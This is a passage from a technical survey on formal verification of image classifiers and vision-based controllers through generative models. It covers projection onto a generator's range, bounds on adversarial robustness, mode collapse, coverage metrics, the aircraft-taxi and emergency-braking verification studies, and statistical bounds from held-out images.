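Digits are the most promising case. Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average certified radius of 2.886 for them, counting misclassified digits as zero, compared with the autoencoder's distance of 2.0. If both figures use pixel values from 0 to 1, and the radii are as large at reconstructed digits as at real ones, the transfer argument could apply to many digits. It is much further from covering the faces in these studies.

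### Projecting the input onto the range

Another approach is to change the classifier so that it only ever sees generated images. Fawzi and colleagues define

f̃(x) = f(G(z\*)), where z\* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖.

The new classifier, f̃, replaces each input with the nearest generated image and then applies f, so it behaves exactly like f on generated images. The in-distribution robustness of f at a generated image x, written r_in(x), is the distance from x to the nearest generated image that f classifies differently. They prove that f̃ keeps its output at x under any change smaller than r_in(x)/2, even if the changed image is outside the generator's range.

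For the proof, let x′ be any image with f̃(x′) ≠ f̃(x), and let p be the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, p is at least as close to x′ as x is, so ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.

But f(p) differs from f(x), so ‖x − p‖ is at least r_in(x), and ‖x − x′‖ is at least half of that.

The generator whose range is a circle shows how large the effect can be. Before projection, the in-distribution robustness at the point (1, 0) was 1.41, but the unconstrained robustness was only 0.034. Projection moves every point along its radius to the circle, so the output, "east" or "west", depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. The shortest path from (1, 0) to a different output now ends at the centre of the circle, a distance of 1, which exceeds the guaranteed 0.71.

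Now take a real image x at distance δ from its nearest generated image x₀. If x′ is within r_in(x₀)/2 − δ of x, then it is within r_in(x₀)/2 of x₀, so f̃ gives x′, x₀ and x the same class. The guaranteed radius at the real image is therefore

r_in(x₀)/2 − δ.

This is positive only if the representation error δ is less than half the in-distribution robustness r_in. Experiments by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this is hard to achieve. They took images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and searched for the smallest changes that altered a classifier's output. For a quarter of the images, the output of an adversarially trained network (one trained on deliberately misleading inputs) could be altered by a change that stayed within the generator's range and was no larger than 0.83% of the average image norm. A 32 × 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1 has a norm of at most 55.4, so for these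 images r_in is at most 0.46 and δ would have to be below 0.23. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 alone contributes about 0.55 to δ.

The same experiments show how much projection could improve robustness if the representation error were negligible. With the adversarially trained network, a change of 0.20% of the image's norm was enough to alter the classification of a quarter of the images when the change could leave the generator's range. With an ordinary network, the change needed was 0.02% of the norm when it could leave the range and 0.59%, about thirty times as much, when it could not.

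A latent certificate does not directly supply r_in either. It covers codes near z₀, while r_in is a distance between images, and a code far outside Z may generate an image very close to x₀. To turn a latent radius ρ into an image distance, we also need a constant c > 0 such that

‖G(z) − G(z₀)‖ ≥ c‖z − z₀‖

for every z. Then r_in(x₀) is at least cρ. The Lipschitz condition on a generator limits how far apart the images of nearby codes can be, which is the opposite of what is needed here.

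A valid radius can certify a wrong answer. When Asim and colleagues recovered a photograph of a man from incomplete measurements by searching a GAN's range, the result lacked his glasses and beard. If projection also removed the glasses, a glasses detector would output "no" for this man, and the theorem would guarantee that small changes to the photograph would not change that output.

### Why exact projection is hard

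The theorem assumes that the program finds the nearest generated image exactly. Because G is nonlinear, ‖G(z) − x‖ can have many local minima, and gradient descent may stop in any of them. With a ReLU generator, the problem is easy within any one region of latent space where G is linear, but there may be far too many regions to search, just as a verifier that follows a segment exactly can produce too many pieces.

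Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) met this difficulty in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* when they searched for misclassified generated images close to a given image. Random starting codes could lead to poor local minima, where the generated images were not at all close to the given one. They had to solve a separate optimisation problem to choose the starting code, and then adjust the balance between closeness and misclassification for each image.

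An approximate projection weakens the guarantee in proportion to its error. If the distance found never exceeds the true minimum by more than η, the proof above gives a radius of (r_in − η)/2. Gradient descent does not guarantee any such η, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the search fails. Defense-GAN, which projects by gradient descent, did well in its first tests, but in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fooled it on 45% of handwritten digits with an attack designed to get around the search.

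### Can any classifier have large enough pixel radii?

The transfer argument needs a classifier with large pixel radii around generated images, and a further theorem by Fawzi and colleagues appears to limit what any classifier can achieve. It measures the gap between real and generated images by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the real images to turn their distribution into the generated one. Suppose this distance is at most δ, and the generator is smooth in the sense that moving a code by t moves the image by at most ω(t), where ω is a concave function. Then every classifier satisfies

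average of r_unc(x) over real images ≤ ω(c) + δ,

where r_unc(x) is the unconstrained robustness at x. The constant c depends only on how the classifier divides the generated images among the classes:

c = Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢΦ(−aᵢ)], with aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(share of generated images outside class i).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The value of c is about 0.80 for two equally common classes and about 0.47 for ten. If the generator's output changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, the limit for ten classes is about 0.47L + δ.

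The proof pairs each real image with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is at most δ. If the classifier gives the two images different classes, moving from the real image to its partner changes the output. If it gives them the same class, the proof continues from the partner to the nearest generated image of another class. Fawzi and colleagues bound the average length of this second step with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also limits how large latent radii can be.

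An average distance is enough here because the theorem concerns average vulnerability. It would not be enough for a certificate, because the transfer argument needs a δ that holds for every image in S. Under this assumption the average representation error is also at most δ, but individual images may lie much further from the range.

The theorem is discouraging only when ω(c) is small, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it is not small for image generators. They trained an ordinary GAN on digits and estimated L at about 27, which would put the limit at about 13. They considered changes of size 1 to 3, so a limit of 13 would not rule out robustness to them. They also object that the theorem's argument requires codes of different classes to lie close together in one latent space. A conditional generator does not meet this requirement because it uses a separate map for each class. Fawzi and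 colleagues had already noted that conditional generators count as non-smooth in their framework.

Zhang and colleagues then proved a limit for conditional generators. If a classifier mislabels at least a share α of each class, the share of images on which it stays correct under every change of size ε is at most about

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

apart from a small allowance for codes at which the smoothness condition fails. With α = 0.05 and ε = L, for example, the limit is 74%. They compared limits of this kind with trained classifiers on 32 × 32 images of ten ImageNet classes. At ε = 2, the limit was 81.8%, while the best classifier withstood their attack on 49.1% of images. At ε = 3, the figures were 80.0% and 27.8%. They conclude that the claimed inevitability of adversarial examples does "not apply to real image distributions".

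That conclusion goes further than the experiment. A GAN produced all the training and test images, so applying the result to photographs again requires an assumption about the representation error. Zhang and colleagues also estimated L by sampling, which tends to underestimate it, but this does not weaken their case because a larger L would raise the limit. The gap between 80.0% and 27.8% leaves open whether a better classifier exists. As indirect evidence that one does, they report that the same classifiers were much more robust when the attack had to stay within the range. However, this attack relies on the difficult search over codes, and every failed search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

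Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where their limit was 10% of the image norm and the classifiers they tested were far below it. So the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret a loose upper limit. For the transfer argument, the calculations of Zhang and colleagues do not rule out a pixel radius of about 3 around most of these small generated images. No classifier they tested came near that radius, though, and surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a pixel certificate.

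## Why do generators leave out parts of the data?

A real photograph can lie far from a generator's range for three reasons. During training, the generator may drop whole kinds of image that the training set contains, which is called mode collapse. Its architecture may be unable to represent images like the photograph, however long it trains. Or the training set may not contain any such images.

Asim and colleagues name all three causes, and their face experiments show how hard they are to separate. CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs they used, mostly shows young, light-skinned people without beards or glasses. When they used a GAN trained on CelebA to recover other photographs, it failed completely to represent darker skin tones and accessories. These features are uncommon in CelebA but not absent, so the dataset is probably not the only cause. GAN training also discourages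 unusual images, because the discriminator learns to reject them.

A decoder might render every face without glasses for any of three reasons. Training may have dropped the glasses, the decoder may have too few latent coordinates to draw them, or nobody in the training photographs wore any. The verifier's output is the same in each case. Better training can fix the first problem and a different architecture can fix the second, but the third requires new photographs of people wearing glasses.

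### Why a smooth generator cannot keep two modes apart

A mode is a cluster of similar images. The Gaussian distribution over a generator's codes has no gap, so a continuous generator that produces images in two modes must also produce every image on some path between them, even if images between the modes never occur in the data.

How much of the output lands in between depends on how steep the generator is. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a lower limit. Suppose that moving a code by one unit moves the image by at most L, the generator's Lipschitz constant, and that a share p of the generated images falls in some set A. Then the share that falls within distance r of A is at least

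Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L).

Let A be one mode of the data, surrounded by empty space of width r. No real data lie in that space, but the share of generated images must grow from p in A alone to the larger value when the space is included. The added share consists of images unlike any real one. The limit holds for any number of latent coordinates or pixels.

Suppose the data take two values, −2 and 2, each with probability 1/2, and the generator has one latent coordinate and Lipschitz constant L = 4. The values are 4 apart, so the generator needs a latent interval of length at least 1 to move from one to the other. Wherever that interval is placed, the generator is least likely to produce values between −2 and 2 if it outputs −2 for every code below the interval, rises at the maximum slope within it, and outputs 2 for every code above it. Only the interval's location is then left to choose.

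| Codes used for the crossing | Output −2 | In the gap | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| 0 to 1 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 to 2 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 to 3 | 97.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Pushing the crossing into the tail removes nearly all the outputs in the gap, along with nearly all the outputs at 2. Whether this helps depends on what the training penalises. By total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set), the centred crossing is closer to the data, at 0.38 against 0.50 for the tail crossing from 2 to 3. But a GAN's training signal comes from a discriminator, which can easily recognise an output of 0.3 as fake, while an output of −2 is identical to a real one. A GAN with limited slope is therefore penalised less for dropping a mode than for producing outputs in the gap.

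Salmona and colleagues also derive a minimum for the total variation distance, which is 0.19 here. They say that their bounds are not tight, and in this example the true minimum is 0.34. A second result concerns data that form two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, a distance d apart. An exact match requires

L ≥ σ exp(d²/8σ²).

With σ = 1, L must be at least 7.4 when d = 4 and at least 5 × 10²¹ when d = 20. No trained network will reach the second value.

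A variational autoencoder trained on 50,000 samples from the case with d = 20 produced both clusters but filled much of the gap. A GAN trained on the same samples left the gap nearly empty but lost parts of the data. With spectral normalisation, which developers often use to stabilise GANs and which here held L to at most 1, the GAN produced only one of the clusters. Allowing values of L from about 5 to 25 brought the second cluster back but made training more prone to collapse.

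It is less clear how far this explains why generators leave out some photographs. Salmona and colleagues say it is an open problem whether natural images form separated modes, and suggest that GANs' good results on faces may be a sign that faces do not. Features that are either present or absent, such as glasses, seem most likely to create gaps between modes.

Conditional generators can avoid some crossings because they have a separate map for each class. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) compares diffusion models on grids of 9 to 900 Gaussian clusters. Models without labels fitted worse as the number of clusters grew, while models that received the cluster's label fitted well even with very many clusters. Conditioning helps only with divisions that somebody has labelled or an algorithm has found.

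### Why verification favours the wrong generator

Verification is easier when L is small, because a steep generator turns even a small latent ball into a large and varied set of images. In the example with two values, reducing the centred crossing to 1% of the output requires an L of about 160, which is forty times as steep. The same theorem covers most invertible flows, where steepness also causes numerical problems.

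The example also shows how choosing a generator by its certificates can favour collapse. Let Z be the codes from −2 to 2, which make up 95% of the distribution, and let the classifier output "left" for negative numbers and "right" for positive ones. If the crossing runs from 2 to 3, every code in Z produces −2, so it is trivial to prove that the classifier outputs "left" throughout Z. If the crossing is centred, codes in Z produce both modes, so no such proof exists, and an engineer would have to certify the two sides separately and leave out the crossing. Someone who picked the generator with the largest share of latent space certifiable for one label would therefore pick the one that hardly ever produces half of the data.

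### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses duplicates in a GAN's samples to estimate how many different images it can produce. A sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones is quite likely to contain a repeat, which is why, in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half. Arora and Zhang drew s images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked at those pairs for duplicates. Exact copies hardly ever occur, because codes vary continuously, so a duplicate here is a pair that a person would call the same picture. If duplicates turn up about half of the time, the generator has roughly s² distinct images.

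For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, 400 generated faces were enough to find near-duplicates, which suggests it produces about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. A GAN trained jointly with an encoder needed 1,000 faces, which suggests about a million distinct ones. Arora and Zhang also tested another GAN on CIFAR-10, one class at a time. It needed 50 samples for cars and frogs and 500 for aeroplanes and ships, which suggests between 2,500 and 250,000 distinct images per class.

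The duplicates did not resemble any training image, so the GANs were not simply memorising. In a rough experiment with DCGAN, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This agrees with earlier theory that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish a diverse distribution from a much less diverse one.

The estimate can be too low for the whole range. If 10% of a generator's outputs are the same image, duplicates will appear early even if the rest are extremely varied. The test also did not work for variational autoencoders, because their faces were too blurred to compare. A count of distinct faces does not identify which faces are missing, and an engineer would need to know that before relying on a certificate.

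### Objects that vanish from the scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured which objects generators leave out. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared the area each class covered. For bedroom generators, they summarised the differences as a single distance, which was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. The distance between two samples of real bedrooms was 5.57. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

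In a generator of church scenes, people, cars and fences covered too little area. Bau and colleagues took photographs containing such objects and searched for the closest image to each that the generator's later layers could produce. The later layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce an object, neither can the whole generator. Large human figures were missing from the reconstructions rather than distorted or blurred, and the scene looked as though nobody had been standing there.

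The search reconstructed generated images with over 99% accuracy, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the missing people were outside the generator's range. The search may do worse on real photographs, and Bau and colleagues added a penalty that kept it close to what the early layers would compute.

The church generator neglected people even though they were more common in the photographs than fountains, so rarity does not fully explain these omissions. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to draw and still produce images of high average quality. A realism check like Fijalkow and Gupta's would not detect a missing pedestrian, because an empty churchyard looks realistic.

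### How far diffusion models have closed the gap

Diffusion models build an image in many small steps, applying the same network each time. Flow-matching models also work in steps, using a network that learns which direction to move from noise towards an image. In both, the whole chain of steps can be very steep even if the network is not. Salmona and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the clusters 20 apart, and it produced both modes with little in between. When they used noisy copies of two handwritten digits instead, the model kept the digits apart but produced them in the wrong proportions.

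Three recent comparisons on ImageNet give broadly consistent results. *CADMA* (2026) measures the share of real images that can be paired with a similar generated image when each generated image is used only once. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) scores the variety of images within each class, and *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. All three scores depend on a separate network to measure similarity.

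| Generator | Paired share | Variety within classes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 0.461 | 17.04 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.571 | – | 0.53 |
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.492 | 22.47 | – |
| LDM (diffusion) | 0.757 | 47.86 | – |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 0.786 | 49.95 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 (flow matching) | – | – | 0.59 |
| Real photographs | – | 54.15 | – |

The best diffusion models do much better than BigGAN on every measure, and their variety comes within about 8% of that of real photographs. But the type of model alone doesn't determine how much of the data a generator covers. ADM, a diffusion model, has a lower paired share than StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and StyleGAN-XL's recall is close to that of DiT, another diffusion model.

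Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the training data. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) found that generated images were less diverse than real ones on all four datasets they examined. They prove that the expected diversity of a random sample, by the entropy measure they use, never falls as the sample grows, so a finite training set tends to understate the diversity of its source. When they trained StyleGAN-XL on half of ImageNet and then on a tenth, the diversity of its output fell each time. Rare conditions may be missing from the training set entirely. If a condition occurs in one photograph out of 100,000, a random training set of 70,000 has about a 50% chance of not containing it.

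Farnia and colleagues also raise diversity by giving more weight to unusual images among those already generated, which increased BigGAN's score from 886 to 947. This doesn't improve a latent certificate, because the generator's range stays the same.

Better coverage makes verification harder. DiT and SiT each ran their network 500 times per image in the recall comparison, and a verifier that treats the generator as a single function of its latent code would have to analyse the entire chain. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate a diffusion model in a few steps, which would shorten the chain considerably. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. Every student beat its teacher when judged on a single image, but the teacher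 overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons when judged on the best of many, because further draws from the student tended to repeat earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues trained several student models from one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, with the same design and data, and much of the difference in variety came from the training objective. Two objectives that push the student's images towards a target distribution made those images less varied. A third, MeanFlow, which trains the student to follow a shortened version of the teacher's path, preserved the variety. The benchmarks test success on written prompts, so they measure coverage of real photographs only indirectly.

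A generator can also avoid poor coverage with a single pass through the network. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* reports a recall of up to 0.62 for a one-step generator, slightly above the multi-step models in the table. This is encouraging for verification, although latent certificates have so far been limited to far smaller networks.

### Which cases are still missing

A generator can have high average coverage and still leave out particular things. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) carried out a modern counterpart to the study of missing objects in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They had four diffusion models generate images from the captions of 10,000 photographs, then compared how strongly 32,000 automatically discovered visual concepts appeared in the photographs and the generated images. The models underproduced concepts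 such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. All four models shared some gaps, but other gaps were specific to one model. Kandinsky left out pans that the other three drew correctly. The errors tended to be largest for concepts that were rare in the photographs.

The shortfall is severe for rare animals and plants. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion on under-represented classes from two nature collections and found a recall of about 0.15, which its improved sampling method raised to at most 0.19. Prompting for a rare case does not reliably produce it. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that prompts such as "a shrimp made of steel" still yield images that lean towards the common version.

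The rarest cases are also the hardest to check. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) generates images of species with only one training photograph, or fewer than five, and reports better results than earlier methods. But for these species it omits one of its usual tests, whether a classifier can recognise them, because nobody can train a reliable classifier from so few photographs.

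## How can coverage be measured, and what does a score add to a proof?

Researchers designed most published coverage scores to rank generators by comparing a sample of generated images with a sample of real ones. But someone relying on a latent certificate needs to know how far real images lie from the images the proof covers. Papers call both quantities "recall", although a generator can do well on one and badly on the other.

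### Scores built from nearest neighbours

The usual scores compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image, rather than pixels. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) takes its features from a classifier trained on natural images and uses them to sort the real and generated images together into 20 clusters. Precision falls when the generator puts many images in clusters that contain few real ones, and recall falls when it puts few images in clusters that contain many real ones.

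*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) replaces the clusters with balls, and the ImageNet recall figures in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* are of this kind. The features are the outputs of a late layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. Around each image, the method draws a ball that reaches as far as the image's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, real or generated. Then

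precision = share of generated images that lie in the ball of some real image,

recall = share of real images that lie in the ball of some generated image.

Isolated images have very large balls, which can distort both scores. Suppose k is 1 and each image has a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 10 for the real images and 4 and 9 for the generated ones. The generated images are 5 apart, so their balls run from −1 to 9 and from 4 to 14, which together contain all four real images. Recall is therefore 100%, even though the generator produced nothing in the cluster from 0 to 2. Precision is also 100%, because the ball around 10 has a radius of 8 and contains both generated images.

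Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed two replacements, density and coverage, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Density is the average number of real images' balls that contain a generated image, divided by k, so it can exceed 1. Their coverage, called the coverage score here to distinguish it from coverage in the general sense, is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. In the example the coverage score is 25%, because only the ball around 10 contains any generated images.

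The coverage score also has a known expected value for a perfect generator. If equal numbers of real and generated images come from the same distribution, each neighbour of a real image is about equally likely to be real or generated. The real image's ball contains no generated image only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability of about 1/2^k. The expected score is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 for the recommended k of 5. Recall has no such formula, and it was only 0.67 when Naeem and colleagues drew the real and generated samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian.

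Another experiment simulated mode collapse by gradually moving generated points from ten clusters into one of them. The coverage score fell steadily, but recall did not drop until that cluster held 90% of the points. The same happened with handwritten digits.

They also used VGG-16 features for photographs. For spoken digits converted into pictures, these features gave a recall of 0.029 and a coverage score of 0.020, while a VGG-16 with random weights gave 0.572 and 0.653 on the same samples. The higher figures are more sensible because the recordings contained a variety of digits, but a score that can change twentyfold with the choice of network is hard to interpret without a reference point.

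### Why the scores cannot be read as shares of the data

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Fourteen of their checks test whether a metric responds correctly to a basic difference between real and generated data. The best of the six diversity metrics passed seven of these, and recall and the coverage score each passed five. The coverage score detected the gradual loss of nine clusters out of ten, but it failed a test in which the generator first lacked some real clusters and later added invented ones.

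All six diversity metrics that Räisä and colleagues tested failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. This is worrying for anyone who wants to know whether a generator omits glasses. They conclude that no current metric is suitable for deciding whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another one. They answer the objection that their data are unrealistically simple by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is reasonable, but a good feature network might spread the difference made by glasses over many features, a possibility they cannot test with their artificial data.

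Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, responded with scores that have an absolute meaning. They compute these scores on features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Their version of coverage counts the generated images in each real image's ball, up to a maximum of k, and then rescales the average. A score of 0.8 means that the generated set covers the data as well as a set with 80% good samples and 20% useless ones would. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it still doesn't identify the missing images or measure their distance from the generator's range.

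More recent experiments show that scores based on these balls can miss damage to images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) encoded 5,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the codes and decoded them. The results were visibly distorted, yet precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 and the coverage score never fell below 0.99. In another test, they treated real ImageNet photographs as the output of a perfect generator. Recall was about 0.5, and it did not improve when they raised the number of "generated" photographs from 10,000 to 50,000. They used k = 1 and different features from the earlier ImageNet comparison, so 0.5 is not a ceiling for the recall figures in that comparison. But since even a perfect generator can score well below 1, a recall of 0.62 does not prove that 38% of photographs are missing.

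Their alternative, Chamfer distance, replaces the balls with the distance from each image to the nearest one in the other set. In the example with one feature, the distances from the four real images are 4, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2.5. Chamfer distance should fall as the set grows, and in the test with real photographs it fell from 10.57 to 9.56.

| Score | What it measures | Where it measures distance |
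|---|---|---|
| Original precision and recall | Shares of real and generated images in each cluster | Features of a classifier trained on natural images |
| Improved precision and recall | Whether an image lies in a ball from the other set | VGG-16 features |
| Density and coverage (Naeem and colleagues) | How many real balls contain generated images | VGG-16 features, trained or random |
| Clipped density and coverage (Salvy and colleagues) | The same, capped and rescaled | DINOv2 features |
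| Chamfer distance (Vashist and colleagues) | Distance to the nearest image in the other set | Inception-v3 or DINOv2 features |
| Recall in the taxi study (Katz and colleagues) | Distance from a real image to the generator's range | Pixel values |

Only the last of these is the distance the transfer condition requires. The others compare finite samples, usually drawn from the whole latent space, while a certificate covers a chosen set Z. A small feature distance also doesn't limit the pixel distance, so it can't be compared with the radius of a pixel certificate.

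### The aircraft taxi study

Katz and colleagues studied a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. A network estimates p and θ from the camera image, and the controller uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues took the images from a flight simulator, which stands in for the real world. They sampled 10,000 states within 11 metres and 30 degrees of the centreline, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each image to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels.

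The generator's two latent variables range from −1 to 1 and are meant to represent what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The first generator was a convolutional GAN, which most verification programs could not handle, so two simpler candidates were trained to replace it. One was trained to copy the first generator's images. The other was trained to fool the first generator's discriminator, but it collapsed and seemed to produce only views of the gaps between dashes.

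To compare the candidates, they took each training image oᵢ, with its state sᵢ, and computed

min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖.

This is the representation error with the state held fixed. The networks are small enough for a verification program to solve the minimisation, so the result does not depend on a gradient search that might get stuck. The distances were clearly smaller for the copying generator. In its worst image, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle, while the collapsed generator's worst image was missing large parts of a dash. Katz and colleagues chose the copying generator.

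The proof divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose, given any state in the cell and any latent code. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft might reach in the next time step. Repeating this calculation produced a set of cells that contains every possible path, along with some impossible ones.

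The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for cells near an edge where the aircraft points outwards, and the aircraft probably does leave the runway from those cells. For starting positions within 10 metres of the centreline and headings within 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centreline after 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

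These results cover only latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. When Katz and colleagues inspected their first verification results, they found that codes near the edge of the latent square often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the edge off, leaving 64% of the original area. Cutting Z after seeing the results is risky, because the discarded images might include realistic ones that the controller handles badly. As a check on this, the distances from the training images to the range did not grow significantly after the cut.

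If they had verified the collapsed generator instead, the proof would have covered only an aircraft whose camera always shows a gap between dashes. The proof would still have been valid even if the controller steered off the runway whenever a dash came into view. The distance measurement revealed the missing dashes, which the verifier's output would not have shown.

However, the measurement used the images on which the original GAN had trained, and a generator may fit those better than new ones. Akinwande and colleagues later tested the chosen generator on frames held out of training and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407. Over 128 pixels, that is a Euclidean distance of about 0.46, slightly less than turning one black pixel halfway to white would produce. This is encouraging, but the original proof covers only the generated images, not images close to them. Katz and colleagues left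 the combination of generated variation and pixel noise for future work.

### Larger images and the same missing link

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak reran the taxi benchmark. With the original method, the reachable region settled after 22 seconds instead of 16, and it contained 661 cells. Much of that region was an artefact of the method, which does not track which steering angle belongs to which state within a cell and rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak then joined two steps of the control loop into one network and analysed it as a whole. This reduced the final region to 240 cells, but the region took 26 seconds to settle. The settling time therefore depends on the method of proof as well as on the aircraft.

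They also verified an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and confined each of the generator's four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01. How much variety this leaves depends on the range used in training. If that range was −1 to 1, as in the taxi study, these limits include one hundred-millionth of the codes. With 20 control decisions per second, simulations found a collision in 3,463 cells, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Halving the control rate reduced the undecided share to 7.4% because the analysis accumulates fewer rounding errors, although the car brakes slightly worse.

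In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled the entire 20-per-second benchmark, proving 6,536 cells safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They also measured how well the benchmark's generator reproduces held-out frames, and the result was much worse than for the runway. The error was 0.1862 per pixel, a distance of about 6.0 over the 32 × 32 image. The generator gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. The results therefore cover every cell in the benchmark, but they apply to generated images that barely resemble what the camera records.

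Akinwande and colleagues' generator replaces the arbitrary latent variables with physical quantities such as the lighting, so a box of codes corresponds to a range of conditions. It has about 30,000 parameters, while the older generator has 430,000. Its error on grey images is only moderately lower, at 0.1667, but it preserves much more of the scene's structure, scoring 0.713 instead of 0.449 on a scale where 1 means identical. For colour images, they settled over 80% of the cells with a generator of this kind. All the frames come from a simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera.

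*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* aims instead to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. Its generator has no latent variables and produces one image per state. Training penalises errors most heavily at pixels that affect the controller, and also penalises any difference between the actions chosen for the real and the generated image. This is a sensible use of a small network's capacity, and it makes the proofs tighter. But it ties the generator to one controller, since another might react to background details that the first ignores. And if the lighting can change while the state stays the same, one image cannot match what the camera sees under each lighting condition.

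*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of dependence explicit for AI systems in general. Its framework has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the taxi study, the generator and the equations of motion together form the world model. The equations are simple and well established, so nearly all the doubt concerns the generator. Dalrymple and colleagues have far broader world models in mind, and measuring how far their predictions are from reality would be much harder than comparing two small images.

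### What held-out images can add

Let q be the probability that a new real image lies further than r from every image generated from Z. Suppose we draw n independent real images that nobody used to build the generator or choose Z, and find that each lies within r of some image generated from Z. The probability of this outcome is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 10,000 and q = 0.03%, it is about 5%, and it is smaller for larger q. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that q is below about 0.03%.

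If none of n images lies beyond r, the limit is about 3/n, so 100 images give 3%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million images. If one of the 10,000 images lies beyond r, the limit rises to about 0.047%, and if ten do, to about 0.17%. We don't have to fix r in advance. Setting it to the largest distance in the sample gives the same limit, because if many new images would lie beyond some distance, at least one image in the sample probably does too. But choosing the best of ten generators on the same images requires a correction, which raises the limit to about 0.053%.

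As in the transfer argument, the search for the nearest generated image can be imperfect, because a missed match only makes the estimate of q more pessimistic.

To combine this with a proof, the verifier must establish the transfer condition with a margin of r, so that f gives the permitted output at every image within r of a generated one. The permitted output depends on the label or state, so each held-out image must be near images generated for its own label. A photograph of a 3 that lies close to the generated 8s would otherwise count as covered, and the certificate would guarantee the wrong answer. If a cell remains undecided, real images from that cell count as uncovered. With these conventions, f can fail only on uncovered images, so

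probability of failure ≤ q < 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

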